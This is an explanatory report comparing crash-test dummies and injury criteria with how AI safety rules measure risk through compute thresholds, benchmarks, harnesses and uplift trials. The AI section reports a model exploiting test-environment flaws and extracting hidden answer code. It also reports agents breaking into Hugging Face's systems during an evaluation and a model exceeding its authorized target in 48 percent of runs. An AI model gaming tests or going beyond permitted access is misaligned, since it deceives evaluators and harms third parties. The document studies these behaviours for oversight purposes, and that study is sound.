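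The male dummy is a less convincing explanation for today's leg and arm injuries, because FMVSS 208 sets no injury limits for the arms or lower legs of any dummy. The lack of limits may matter more for these injuries than the dummy's sex, since a better female dummy without them would give carmakers no new legal reason to protect women's ankles.

### The difference narrowed before the dummies changed

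Noh and colleagues' results by model year show when women's extra risk of death began to fall:

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death, average of drivers and front passengers |
|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 21.3% |
| 1990–1994 | 21.6% |
| 1995–1999 | 13.6% |
| 2000–2004 | 9.7% |
| 2005–2009 | 10.0% |
| 2010–2014 | 8.0% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% |

More than half of the fall came before the small female dummy could have had much effect. That dummy entered the federal frontal test in 2003, the side test in 2010 and all of the US NCAP crash tests with 2011 models. It is largely a scaled-down model of a man, and these tests did not use a dummy designed from data on women at any point in the period.

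Women's extra risk fell as restraints improved. Among belted people, it was 21.0 percent in vehicles without air bags, 9.7 percent in those with two front air bags, and 5.8 percent in those that also had pretensioners, which tighten the belt, and load limiters, which then limit its force. Equipment developed mainly with a male dummy therefore seems to have helped women more than men.

This is strong evidence that designing cars around a male dummy does not necessarily make them relatively worse for women over time. It is weaker evidence that the dummy did not matter, because the gap in deaths might have closed sooner if carmakers had tested with women in mind. Some carmakers may also have used small female dummies before the law required it. The gap in moderate injuries has lasted longer than the gap in deaths.

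Side impacts are another reason to expect only modest gains from adding a female dummy. IIHS has used a small female dummy in its side test since 2003, yet when a car was hit on the occupant's own side, women's risk of death stayed about 20 percent higher than men's, even among belted occupants of cars with side air bags.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

Researchers could compare women with men of the same height. The difference in injury rates should mostly disappear if size and seating position explain it, but some should remain if bone strength or pelvis shape contributes. Craig and colleagues' adjustment for height partly makes this comparison, but men's and women's heights overlap too little for it to be conclusive. Among people whose height was recorded, the tallest group contained 18,158 men and 474 women. Crash investigators would also need to record how far forward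 each seat was.

Computer models of the body let researchers vary the skeleton's shape and the seating position separately, which makes their effects easier to distinguish. NHTSA reports that in one such study, both affected chest injuries in frontal crashes. This suggests that neither explanation is sufficient alone, although the finding depends on how well the models represent real tissue.

Researchers could test the dummy's role by comparing injuries in the same car before and after engineers retuned its restraints for women, a method Kahane used for other safety equipment. If women's injuries fell more than men's, the original tuning would be part of the cause. That result would not rule out anatomy, because a weaker rib cage may need a gentler belt. In that case the body and the restraint would both be causes, though carmakers can change only the restraint. NHTSA is planning laboratory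 and computer studies to find out which belts and air bags would protect women as well as they protect men.

### Older and heavier occupants

Age affects survival much more than sex does. The ratios here are rough calculations from the coefficients that Noh and colleagues published for all model years, and they assume a 35-year-old man in the passenger seat. In a similar crash, a male driver of 65 is about 2.7 times as likely to die as a male driver of 35, while a female driver of 35 is about 1.3 times as likely to die as a male driver of the same age. By 65, the difference between the sexes almost disappears. Most of the vehicles in this sample had no air bags, so the exact ratios may not apply to modern cars, but the effect of age agrees with what Neathery found in cadavers.

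Age, height, belt use and seating position also matter in modern cars. In an NHTSA study of deaths among belted people in recent frontal crashes, personal factors like these contributed to 32 percent of the women's deaths and 18 percent of the men's.

The effect of weight is harder to study, partly because height or weight was missing for 35 percent of the people in Craig's data. After the researchers filled in the missing values, about a fifth of the occupants had a BMI of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The mid-size male dummy has a BMI of about 25.

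## How are women and other underrepresented occupants being added to the tests?

The small female Hybrid III is the only dummy that represents a woman in official frontal crash tests, and engineers designed it by scaling down the mid-size male dummy. NHTSA has finished designing a replacement shaped like a woman, but has not yet determined what injury risk its readings correspond to. Both dummies represent a very small woman, so some researchers also want one that represents a woman of average size.

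### The small female Hybrid III

Dummy designers derived a small woman and a large man from a mid-size man, using ratios of length and mass. According to SAFER's *Analysis of the 3D H-Point Machine in Relation to Diversity*, a Swedish report, the small female dummy is a "downscaled man" that is 151 centimetres tall and weighs 48 kilograms (American sources usually give 49). Only about 5 percent of women are smaller.

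The THOR-05F's chest is a poor match for a human one. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gave it 4.25 on NHTSA's biofidelity scale, where an ordinary cadaver would score about 1.

In the United States, the dummy sits in the front seats in FMVSS 208 tests and in the front passenger seat in NCAP's frontal test. UN regulations also use it in frontal tests, but their side-impact tests use only the mid-size man. Euro NCAP gave it a larger role in January 2026. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, describe the new frontal tests:

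| Test | Driver | Front passenger | Rear seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset crash with a moving barrier, 50 km/h | Mid-size man | Small woman | Two children |
| Full-width crash, 35 km/h | Small woman | Mid-size man | Small woman |
| Sled test, 50 km/h | Mid-size man | Large man | None |
| Sled test, 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman | None |

Euro NCAP added the 35 km/h crash because many injuries happen in fairly mild crashes, especially to older people. The test should also encourage belts and air bags that adjust to the occupant and the crash, since a belt firm enough for a large man at 56 km/h may be needlessly hard on a small woman at 35 km/h. Euro NCAP used to score adult protection by taking the worse of the driver's and front passenger's results for each body region, but now each seat earns its own points, and the small female dummy counts as much as the male driver dummy in the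 offset crash.

None of the dummies in these tests represents an old person, so Euro NCAP accounts for age in its injury limits. In tests at 35 and 50 km/h, a car earns full marks if the small female dummy's chest compresses by 18 millimetres or less, and none at 34 millimetres, the compression at which half of 65-year-olds would suffer a serious injury. FMVSS 208 allows 52 millimetres on the same dummy. Euro NCAP derived the 18-millimetre limit by scaling the 22-millimetre limit for the mid-size man, so its limits still depend partly on data for men.

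### THOR-05F

Between 2015 and 2018, NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes of THOR-05F, the small female version of THOR. NHTSA released the finished design on 20 November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design for First-of-its-Kind Advanced Female* (2025), the dummy has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. The department also stated that the dummy's shape and crash response were based on female bodies.

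The first design survived six crashes in the front seats, at 30 and 56 km/h. Rear-seat sled tests at 56 km/h were harsher because the belt had no pretensioner or load limiter, and they permanently bent the dummy's ribs, broke sensors and caused data loss. Engineers then changed the chest's materials, shape and sensor positions. They measured the distances between 60 points on the new ribs before and after the same sled test, and none changed by as much as 3 millimetres. The stronger chest was only slightly less humanlike, with a biofidelity score of 1.5 instead of 1.4.

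NHTSA analysed more than 570 qualification tests to measure the dummy's consistency. Technicians repeated 19 kinds of impact five times in each of six series, using three dummies in NHTSA's laboratory and one sent to three others. The coefficient of variation stayed below NHTSA's target of 10 percent for every measurement, but several measurements were well above the 5 percent that engineers usually call good. Compression of the lower chest varied by 8.5 percent, yet a dummy must come within 10 percent of the average to qualify for crash tests. If the readings follow a normal distribution, almost a quarter of NHTSA's lower-chest readings would fall outside that range. Laboratories may therefore have to adjust or replace chest parts often.

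The department's statement that the dummy's response comes from female bodies is only partly true of the chest. Hutter and colleagues compared the upper chest with results from six small female cadavers. For the lower chest, they used a corridor from seven tests on male cadavers, scaled down to a small woman's size. The dummy scored between 1.70 and 1.89 against the female data, but 1.51 for force and 0.48 for compression against the scaled male data. The upper and lower chest differ in other ways, so the gap in scores does not prove that the design is still too male. But the lower-chest scores could change once researchers have tested enough female cadavers.

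The larger gap is in the injury criteria. Researchers develop these by putting a female cadaver and the dummy through the same impact, then relating the cadaver's injuries to the dummy's readings. Without enough of these paired tests, a carmaker can learn that one belt loads the dummy's pelvis less than another, but not how many women either belt would injure. In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA described criteria for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, hip, shin and ankle as still under development.

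The ankle criterion could matter most, because moderate foot and ankle injuries are much more common among women and FMVSS 208 does not limit loads on the lower legs. NHTSA is also comparing how female dummies and cadavers respond when the foot is on the brake versus the accelerator.

After NHTSA proposes limits, it plans to crash pairs of identical cars, one with THOR-05F and one with the small Hybrid III, and compare the injury risks estimated from each dummy. This could reveal an absurd limit. But if the results differ, the comparison cannot show which dummy is right, and NHTSA wants to replace the Hybrid III.

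### When will the new dummy count?

The November 2025 release of the female dummy THOR-05F let manufacturers build it and carmakers try it. It did not require carmakers to use the dummy, although NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that American carmakers would "soon be required" to use dummies representative of women. The Department of Transportation said it would consider THOR-05F for ratings and compliance tests only after publishing a final rule. NBC News reported that new-car tests were not expected to use the dummy until 2027 or 2028.

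NHTSA's report to Congress gave no date for that rule. The agency said only that it aimed to meet or beat the deadlines in its 2024 plan for NCAP. It still had to finish the injury criteria, the seating procedures, a new biofidelity report and tests in a range of cars. The male THOR is further along, yet more than two years after proposing it, NHTSA had not decided what to do next. A legal requirement for THOR-05F by 2028 therefore looks unlikely, though it might be used in ratings sooner.

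Euro NCAP is considering the THOR-05F dummy for its 2029 ratings. Its frontal working group has run barrier and sled tests with the dummy and will use the results to decide whether to adopt it.

The side-impact version, WorldSID-05F, is further behind. In early tests, its chest did not respond enough like a human chest, and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the artificial flesh. The first redesigned parts broke too easily. A second design, with a different rib material, did better in computer simulations, and a manufacturer was making the physical parts at the time of NHTSA's report. NHTSA will not develop injury criteria for the dummy until its chest is acceptable.

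### Small women or average women?

The argument for testing with dummies near the extremes of size is that a car that protects both a small woman and a mid-size man should also protect the people in between. This is a good argument based on size alone, because a University of Michigan survey put the average American woman at about 162 centimetres and 62 kilograms, almost exactly midway between the small female and mid-size male dummies. Tests with the small dummy also reveal dangers that tests with an average one might miss, such as sitting very close to an air bag.

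The argument is weaker if women differ from men in ways other than size, or if a restraint's performance does not change smoothly with occupant size. A self-adjusting belt could have a good setting for each dummy and a poor one for people whose size falls between them. NHTSA has not settled the question and wants more tests on average-size female cadavers, partly to find out whether a dummy of that size is needed.

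The argument does not apply to rear impacts, because those tests use only one size of adult dummy. Euro NCAP's July 2026 procedure, *Crash Protection*, specifies BioRID, a mid-size male dummy with a flexible spine, and IIHS uses it too. A mid-size man is taller and heavier than 90 to 95 percent of women.

Astrid Linder, a Swedish road safety researcher, has long argued for a dummy that represents an average woman. She told Autocar India that tests with a model of an average man cannot show how well new cars protect women. In her view, men's and women's skeletons and organs are broadly alike, and the difference that matters in a low-speed rear impact is the shape of the upper body, including shoulder width and the height of the torso's centre of gravity. Insurance records give her case some support, showing that whiplash protection systems reduced the risk of permanent impairment about 30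 percent more for men than for women.

### The Saab and Audi tests

In September 2026, Linder, Anders Kullgren and Mats Svensson published tests of seats from the Saab 9-3 and Audi A4. They chose these seats because records of real crashes showed that each protected men's and women's necks differently. They tested each seat at 16 km/h with an average male dummy and an average female one. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from a dummy of one sex do not adequately predict how the other will respond.

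*Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies* (Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson, 2026) describes a separate set of six sled tests that helps to explain the Saab result. The seat had a head restraint that moves during a rear impact, a system that had reduced injuries more for men than for women. Both dummies' heads met the restraint early, and both dummies scored well below the recommended limit on the usual neck injury criterion, which measures how sharply the top of the torso moves forwards relative to the head. But a related measure, for the head being pushed forwards relative to the torso, was almost twice as high for the female dummy, so the restraint may have pushed the dummy's head too far forwards.

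If so, a female dummy alone would not have revealed the problem, because it passed on the usual criterion. The test would also need a limit on how far the head moves forward, and researchers would have to establish how much forward movement causes injury.

The female dummy in these six tests was a prototype made largely from male parts. Carlsson, Davidsson and Svensson (2026) describe how they built it in *Improvement and Evaluation of the 50th Percentile Female Prototype Rear Impact Dummy*. They shortened BioRID's spine, removed ballast from its head, and fitted forearms and lower legs from the small Hybrid III. To make the back more flexible, they cut into the rubber torso and reduced the diameter of ten steel rods in the spine from 8 to 6.1 millimetres. Because a rod's resistance to twisting depends on the fourth power of its diameter, the thinner rods had about a third of their original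 resistance.

They then checked the prototype in a single sled test at 7 km/h against results from six women of about average size. The top of its back rotated by 15 degrees, compared with 13 in the previous version and an average of 24 in the volunteers. But its head moved 102 millimetres backwards relative to the base of the neck, about twice the volunteers' average and much further than in the previous version. Because the Saab tests were more than twice as fast, nobody knows how accurately the dummy represented women in them. Some of the difference between the male and female dummies could have come from inaccuracies in the prototype.

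The Saab and Audi study also used only two seats, which is too few to show that a pair of dummies can predict which seats protect women badly, especially since the researchers chose the seats for their known injury records. A stronger test would use many seats and have the researchers make predictions before seeing the records.

Euro NCAP is evaluating another average female dummy, EvaRID, which also derives from BioRID. It began as a computer model, and engineers produced the first physical prototypes in 2025. UNECE's *EuroNCAP whiplash tests with EVARID* (2026), a summary for the UN body that writes vehicle regulations, reports that in tests of recent seats, EvaRID's head touched the restraint earlier than the male dummy's but for a shorter time. Its neck forces were higher, and the usual neck injury criterion was also higher in several tests. Engineers still have to check its repeatability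 and develop assessment criteria. Euro NCAP aims to use it in front seats in 2029.

### What human body models can add

Each new dummy takes years to develop and represents one body. A human body model can be altered much faster because it exists only in a computer. It represents bones, organs and flesh as many small pieces, each with the measured properties of its tissue. The computer then calculates, in tiny time steps, how the pieces stretch and push against each other in a crash.

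Researchers can represent an older person by giving the model thinner or weaker bones, and a heavier person by adding soft tissue between the lap belt and the pelvis. NHTSA has sponsored statistical descriptions of the rib cage and pelvis, based on medical scans, so that models can represent different body shapes. Its researchers have used the models to study how pedal stiffness and the distance from the knee to the dashboard affect ankle injuries in men and women. They have also used average male and female models to find belts and air bags that would minimize brain and chest injuries in frontal crashes.

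Even a detailed human body model can have basic errors in its dimensions. *Development of a Human Body Model (THUMS Version 7) to Simulate Kinematics* (Matsuda, Kobayashi and colleagues) describes an update of Toyota's models of a small woman, a mid-size man and a large man. In the previous version, the small woman's pelvis was 223 millimetres wide, while the measured average was 260. The mid-size man had 60 millimetres of soft tissue in front of the hip bone, where the belt should catch, while the average was 20. The update matched both averages almost exactly. But it left the woman's soft tissue at 16 millimetres, while the average was 29, which could make the simulated belt grip her pelvis better than a real one would.

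To validate a model, researchers simulate an experiment on a cadaver and compare the results. Toyota started with individual body parts, checking how a lap belt slid over the pelvis, how the abdomen resisted a load and when the lower spine broke. It then simulated frontal impacts with the whole body in a reclined seat. The choice of body model matters at each step. For a belt test on a male cadaver 183 centimetres tall and weighing 104 kilograms, Toyota used its large male model, which is 5 centimetres taller and 3 kilograms heavier.

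### The shortage of female cadavers

Researchers need data from women of about average size to fully validate a model of an average woman. NHTSA supports the development of such a model but needs more frontal sled tests on female cadavers of that size. It is also collecting data from women aged 70 or over and from obese women so that researchers can check models of these groups.

Some new experiments repeat old ones that used men. Researchers have repeated the naval volunteers' sled runs with small female cadavers to obtain neck data, and others are testing reclined women in conditions already used for men. Another group is measuring how much the ribs, organs and breast tissue each contribute to the chest's resistance. A side-impact study will use small women aged 60 or over with poor bone quality, for whom a chest limit based on younger or stronger bodies is most likely to fail.

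A computer can generate a thousand models of female rib cages in less time than it takes to prepare one cadaver, which helps researchers find out which differences in shape might matter. But the models all use the same assumptions about how female bone and tissue behave, and running more simulations will not reveal whether those assumptions are wrong.

### Where simulations already count

Simulations already affect safety ratings, mostly through computer models of dummies rather than people. Of the 100 points Euro NCAP awards for crash protection, 20 come from sled tests combined with simulations. For frontal impacts, a carmaker first shows that its simulation agrees with two physical sled tests. It then simulates other combinations of body size, seat and speed, and the results count towards the score.

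Euro NCAP scores far-side impacts, where the car is struck on the side away from the driver, from simulations and uses physical tests only to check them. Since 2026, it has chosen those physical tests at random from the simulations a carmaker submits, which makes it risky to submit a simulation that makes the car look safer than it is. IIHS also accepts simulated sled tests in its new whiplash rating, according to its *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Rating Guidelines (Version II)* (2026). Simulations can cover more occupant sizes and crash speeds than a laboratory could afford to test, but even a perfect simulation of the small Hybrid III would reproduce the physical dummy's unrealistic chest.

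Human body models have a smaller role. To qualify for full marks in the frontal simulations, a carmaker must submit results from a model of a mid-size man, but the injuries the model predicts do not change the score. The carmaker must first show Euro NCAP that the model reproduces a wide range of cadaver tests and still works properly with the carmaker's software.

Human body models can already influence a side-impact score in one case. Moving the male WorldSID dummy's arm slightly can double the compression of its top chest rib from 20 to 40 millimetres, which raises the estimated injury risk from zero to 50 percent. Some carmakers responded with designs that lift the dummy's arm out of the way. Euro NCAP may now assess that rib less strictly if the carmaker shows, partly with a human body model, that the arm's position would not increase the load on a real person's chest.

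Euro NCAP plans to start scoring human body models in 2029, including one of an average woman, for whom no frontal dummy exists. A UN working group on equitable occupant protection will consider a similar approach for binding rules at a workshop in Tokyo in November 2026. According to UNECE, the aim is to protect people of different heights, weights, shapes and seating positions in frontal crashes, and the group will discuss what dummies and human body models could each contribute.

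## What do AI safety rules measure, and how sound are the measurements?

Rules for the most capable AI models also impose duties based on measurements. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Lawmakers and developers worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might break into other people's computers while carrying out a task. As with car crashes, nobody can study these harms by letting them happen, so the rules use substitutes, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or its scores in tests. The evidence linking these substitutes to real harm is much weaker than the evidence from Kroell's experiments linking chest compression to injury.

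### What triggers a duty?

The simplest substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Ten thousand processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that number in about 12 days. The developer must then evaluate the model for serious risks, and an EU code of practice describes how. Some American state laws use both training compute and the developer's revenue. Revenue helps lawmakers identify companies that can afford to comply, but it does not show which models are dangerous.

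The advantage of compute over a dummy's readings is that two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same number, so measuring it would probably meet the Sixth Circuit's definition of an objective test. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A comparable rule for cars would use engine size, which is easy to measure and related to top speed but does not show how well a car protects people.

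The EU treats its threshold on computing operations as a starting point. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and the models it covers may change over time. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. Such a dispute would depend on capability tests, so errors in those tests matter even though the initial threshold is a count of operations.

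Developers also set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards.

### How does a developer decide?

FMVSS 208 limits the chest compression of a specified dummy to 63 millimetres. The AI developers' thresholds instead describe in words what a model could do or help somebody do, so people have to judge whether the test results match the description.

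Some tests exist largely to inform these decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of software problems as part of the company's work on its Preparedness Framework. The ability to complete software tasks was then a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for models acting on their own.

Outside evaluators also combine measurements with judgement. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR considered this in line with the existing trend and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The range was wide, but a rough estimate was enough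 for this judgement because METR had already concluded that modest improvements on the earlier models were unlikely to be dangerous.

A decision can also rest on very little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable plan would need, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because there were few participants and one had a very unusual result, Reflection wrote that it could "only conclude" that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample makes it hard to detect a difference between two models, and even a clear finding of no difference would not show that both were harmless.

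Crash regulators also rely on judgement, as Eppinger and colleagues acknowledged. But NHTSA makes the judgement once, publishes the resulting limit, and applies it to every carmaker. An AI developer judges its own model after seeing the results, often when it has a product ready to release.

### Faulty tests

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. In 2026, users found serious faults in three of the best-known benchmarks.

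SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the fix. Experts chose the 500 problems after reviewing 1,699, each checked by three people.

The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

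The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the full set. If the other problems were all sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had very little room left to distinguish better models from worse ones.

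OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and correction when given only its identification number. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also recall parts of the benchmark. Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

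OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of those, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249, or 34.1 percent.

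Model scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

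FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This gives OpenAI an opportunity to improve its scores that its competitors lack, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

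These corrections came far faster than NHTSA's correction of the dummy jacket, which came almost 11 years after the carmakers' petition. But a faulty benchmark can affect decisions before anyone finds the fault, and OpenAI acknowledges that it uses such scores in its safety decisions. For those decisions, underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because the model may cross a threshold unnoticed.

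### One model, several scores

Even when the tasks are sound, a score depends on the test procedure. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment instead of doing the task. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

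METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In 1986 NHTSA refused to shorten the time interval used to calculate the head injury criterion as far as 17 milliseconds because doing so would have changed the results, though by much less than a factor of 24.

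None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheats removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

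METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which is the kind of model the threshold is most needed to identify.

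OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's public account because the account drew on confidential information, whereas a carmaker has no right to approve NHTSA's findings about its cars. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, is another example. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each position and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI had designed for its models.

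The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. These features affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features, well above its best score without them.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions, while the other harness gives a better idea of what a customer could achieve. For a safety decision, the higher score is usually more relevant, because somebody trying to misuse a model would choose the setup that worked best.

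Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different harness, the standard one. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which was still a very large improvement but smaller than the headlines implied.

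Compute thresholds also don't account for the harness effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model received no further training, so its training compute was unchanged.

### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

A test can be free of errors, give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at major research conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.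 Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

About a fifth of the reviewed articles did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, nearly half used definitions that other researchers would dispute. Safety benchmarks are especially prone to disputed definitions because "harmlessness" has no agreed meaning. The review covers work up to 2024. When two experts coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

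In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same property should put the models in roughly the same order. After removing eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and the rankings from some pairs were unrelated or tended to run in opposite directions. A regulator who required "a bias test" could therefore get very different answers depending on which one a developer picked. This does not prove that the tests were badly made, because a word like "bias" can cover several distinct properties.

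One widely used bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings based on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning tests than with rankings from other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a developer could appear to have reduced bias just by making its model better at reasoning.

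Two benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, also tended to agree more closely than two meant to measure the same thing. A score can be useful for prediction without measuring what it is named for, as with thigh force in Kahane's study of crash tests, but it may stop being useful once developers try to improve it.

### From test scores to real harm

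The experiments most like the cadaver tests compare what people achieve with and without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

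Four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of significance. Its members got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that the models increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

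The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have an enormous effect, but weak evidence that they had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A much larger trial or easier tasks would have given a clearer answer.

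The study is weaker evidence about newer models. Some failures occurred because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and better models may well make fewer such mistakes. Other failures occurred because the manual work was difficult. Both groups found YouTube more helpful for that work than any single model, and improvements in written advice may not solve the problem as quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

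Tests on a computer give more worrying results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on biology tasks that also require software, and reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts. The results leave out questions that a model refused to answer. That is sensible for finding out what a model could do, but it overstates the help available from a model that usually refuses. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices using only the internet.

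These findings do not contradict the laboratory trial, because analysing data and keeping cells alive are different skills. But regulators still have nothing like an injury risk function, because nobody can yet estimate how much each extra benchmark point changes the chance of a biological attack. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, and these trials could help show how well computer-based scores predict practical success.

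### Capability and safety

Most of these tests measure capability, which is what a model can do. Whether it will do something harmful is a separate question.

| Test | What it records | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Software problems solved | Capability |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems solved | Capability |
| ARC-AGI-3 | How efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games | Capability |
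| METR's time horizon | Length of software task completed half the time | Capability relevant to automated AI research |
| ABC-Bench | Performance on biology tasks | Capability that somebody could misuse |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Novices' success with and without models | Practical help to people |
| OpenAI's test of authorized limits | How often a model goes beyond its permitted target | Behaviour |

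Capability tests are still relevant to safety. A model that can't do something dangerous won't do it, whatever its tendencies or its user's intentions, so a reliably low score can be reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, because the same ability may help a researcher design a vaccine or an attacker design a weapon. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well.

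OpenAI's test of authorized limits measures behaviour more directly. The company built it after its agents, models working on their own, broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in its released products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

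This result is more relevant to safety than any mathematics score, but it comes from the company selling the model. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. A result of zero is also hard to interpret without the sample size. Zero failures in 100 independent runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, which could matter for a model that performs millions of tasks.

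### Models that recognize a test

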